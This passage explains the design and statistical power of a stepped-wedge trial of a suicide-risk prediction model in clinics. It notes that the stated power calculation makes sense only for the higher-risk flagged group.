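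In a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic starts with usual care, and clinics switch to the new approach in random order. The researchers can compare clinics that have switched with those that haven't, while allowing for changes over time. The researchers acknowledge that this design is less rigorous than an ordinary trial in which separate groups of clinics run side by side, but they chose it because health system leaders didn't want to delay the model in some clinics longer than necessary.

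The three systems already ask patients about suicidal thoughts and offer safety planning, so the model can help mainly by flagging people those questions miss. A clinician who sees a flag should use the Columbia scale even if the patient skipped the PHQ-9 or denied suicidal thoughts. There may be many such patients. McCarthy's presentation reports that 72% of suicides occurred among VHA patients who had screened negative on the PHQ-9 question.

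Stumbo and colleagues expected the model in their trial to flag 4% to 5% of patients. The trial's main outcome is a suicide attempt, fatal or not, within 90 or 180 days of a visit. They calculated that the trial would have more than 80% power to detect a 1.5-percentage-point difference in attempt rates, but they expected only 0.6% of patients to attempt suicide within 90 days. A rate of 0.6% can't fall by that much, so the calculation makes sense only for a higher-risk group.

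If it refers to flagged patients, about 5.4% of whom might attempt suicide within 90 days, the trial could detect a fall to about 3.9%. That is a reduction of more than a quarter (own calculation), larger than the 17% that Ross and colleagues assumed for safety planning and phone calls. The trial could fail to detect a smaller benefit.

Syfrah (2023), which also reproduces this trial's registration, gives January 2026 as the trial's completion date. The researchers do not appear to have published results by early December 2026.
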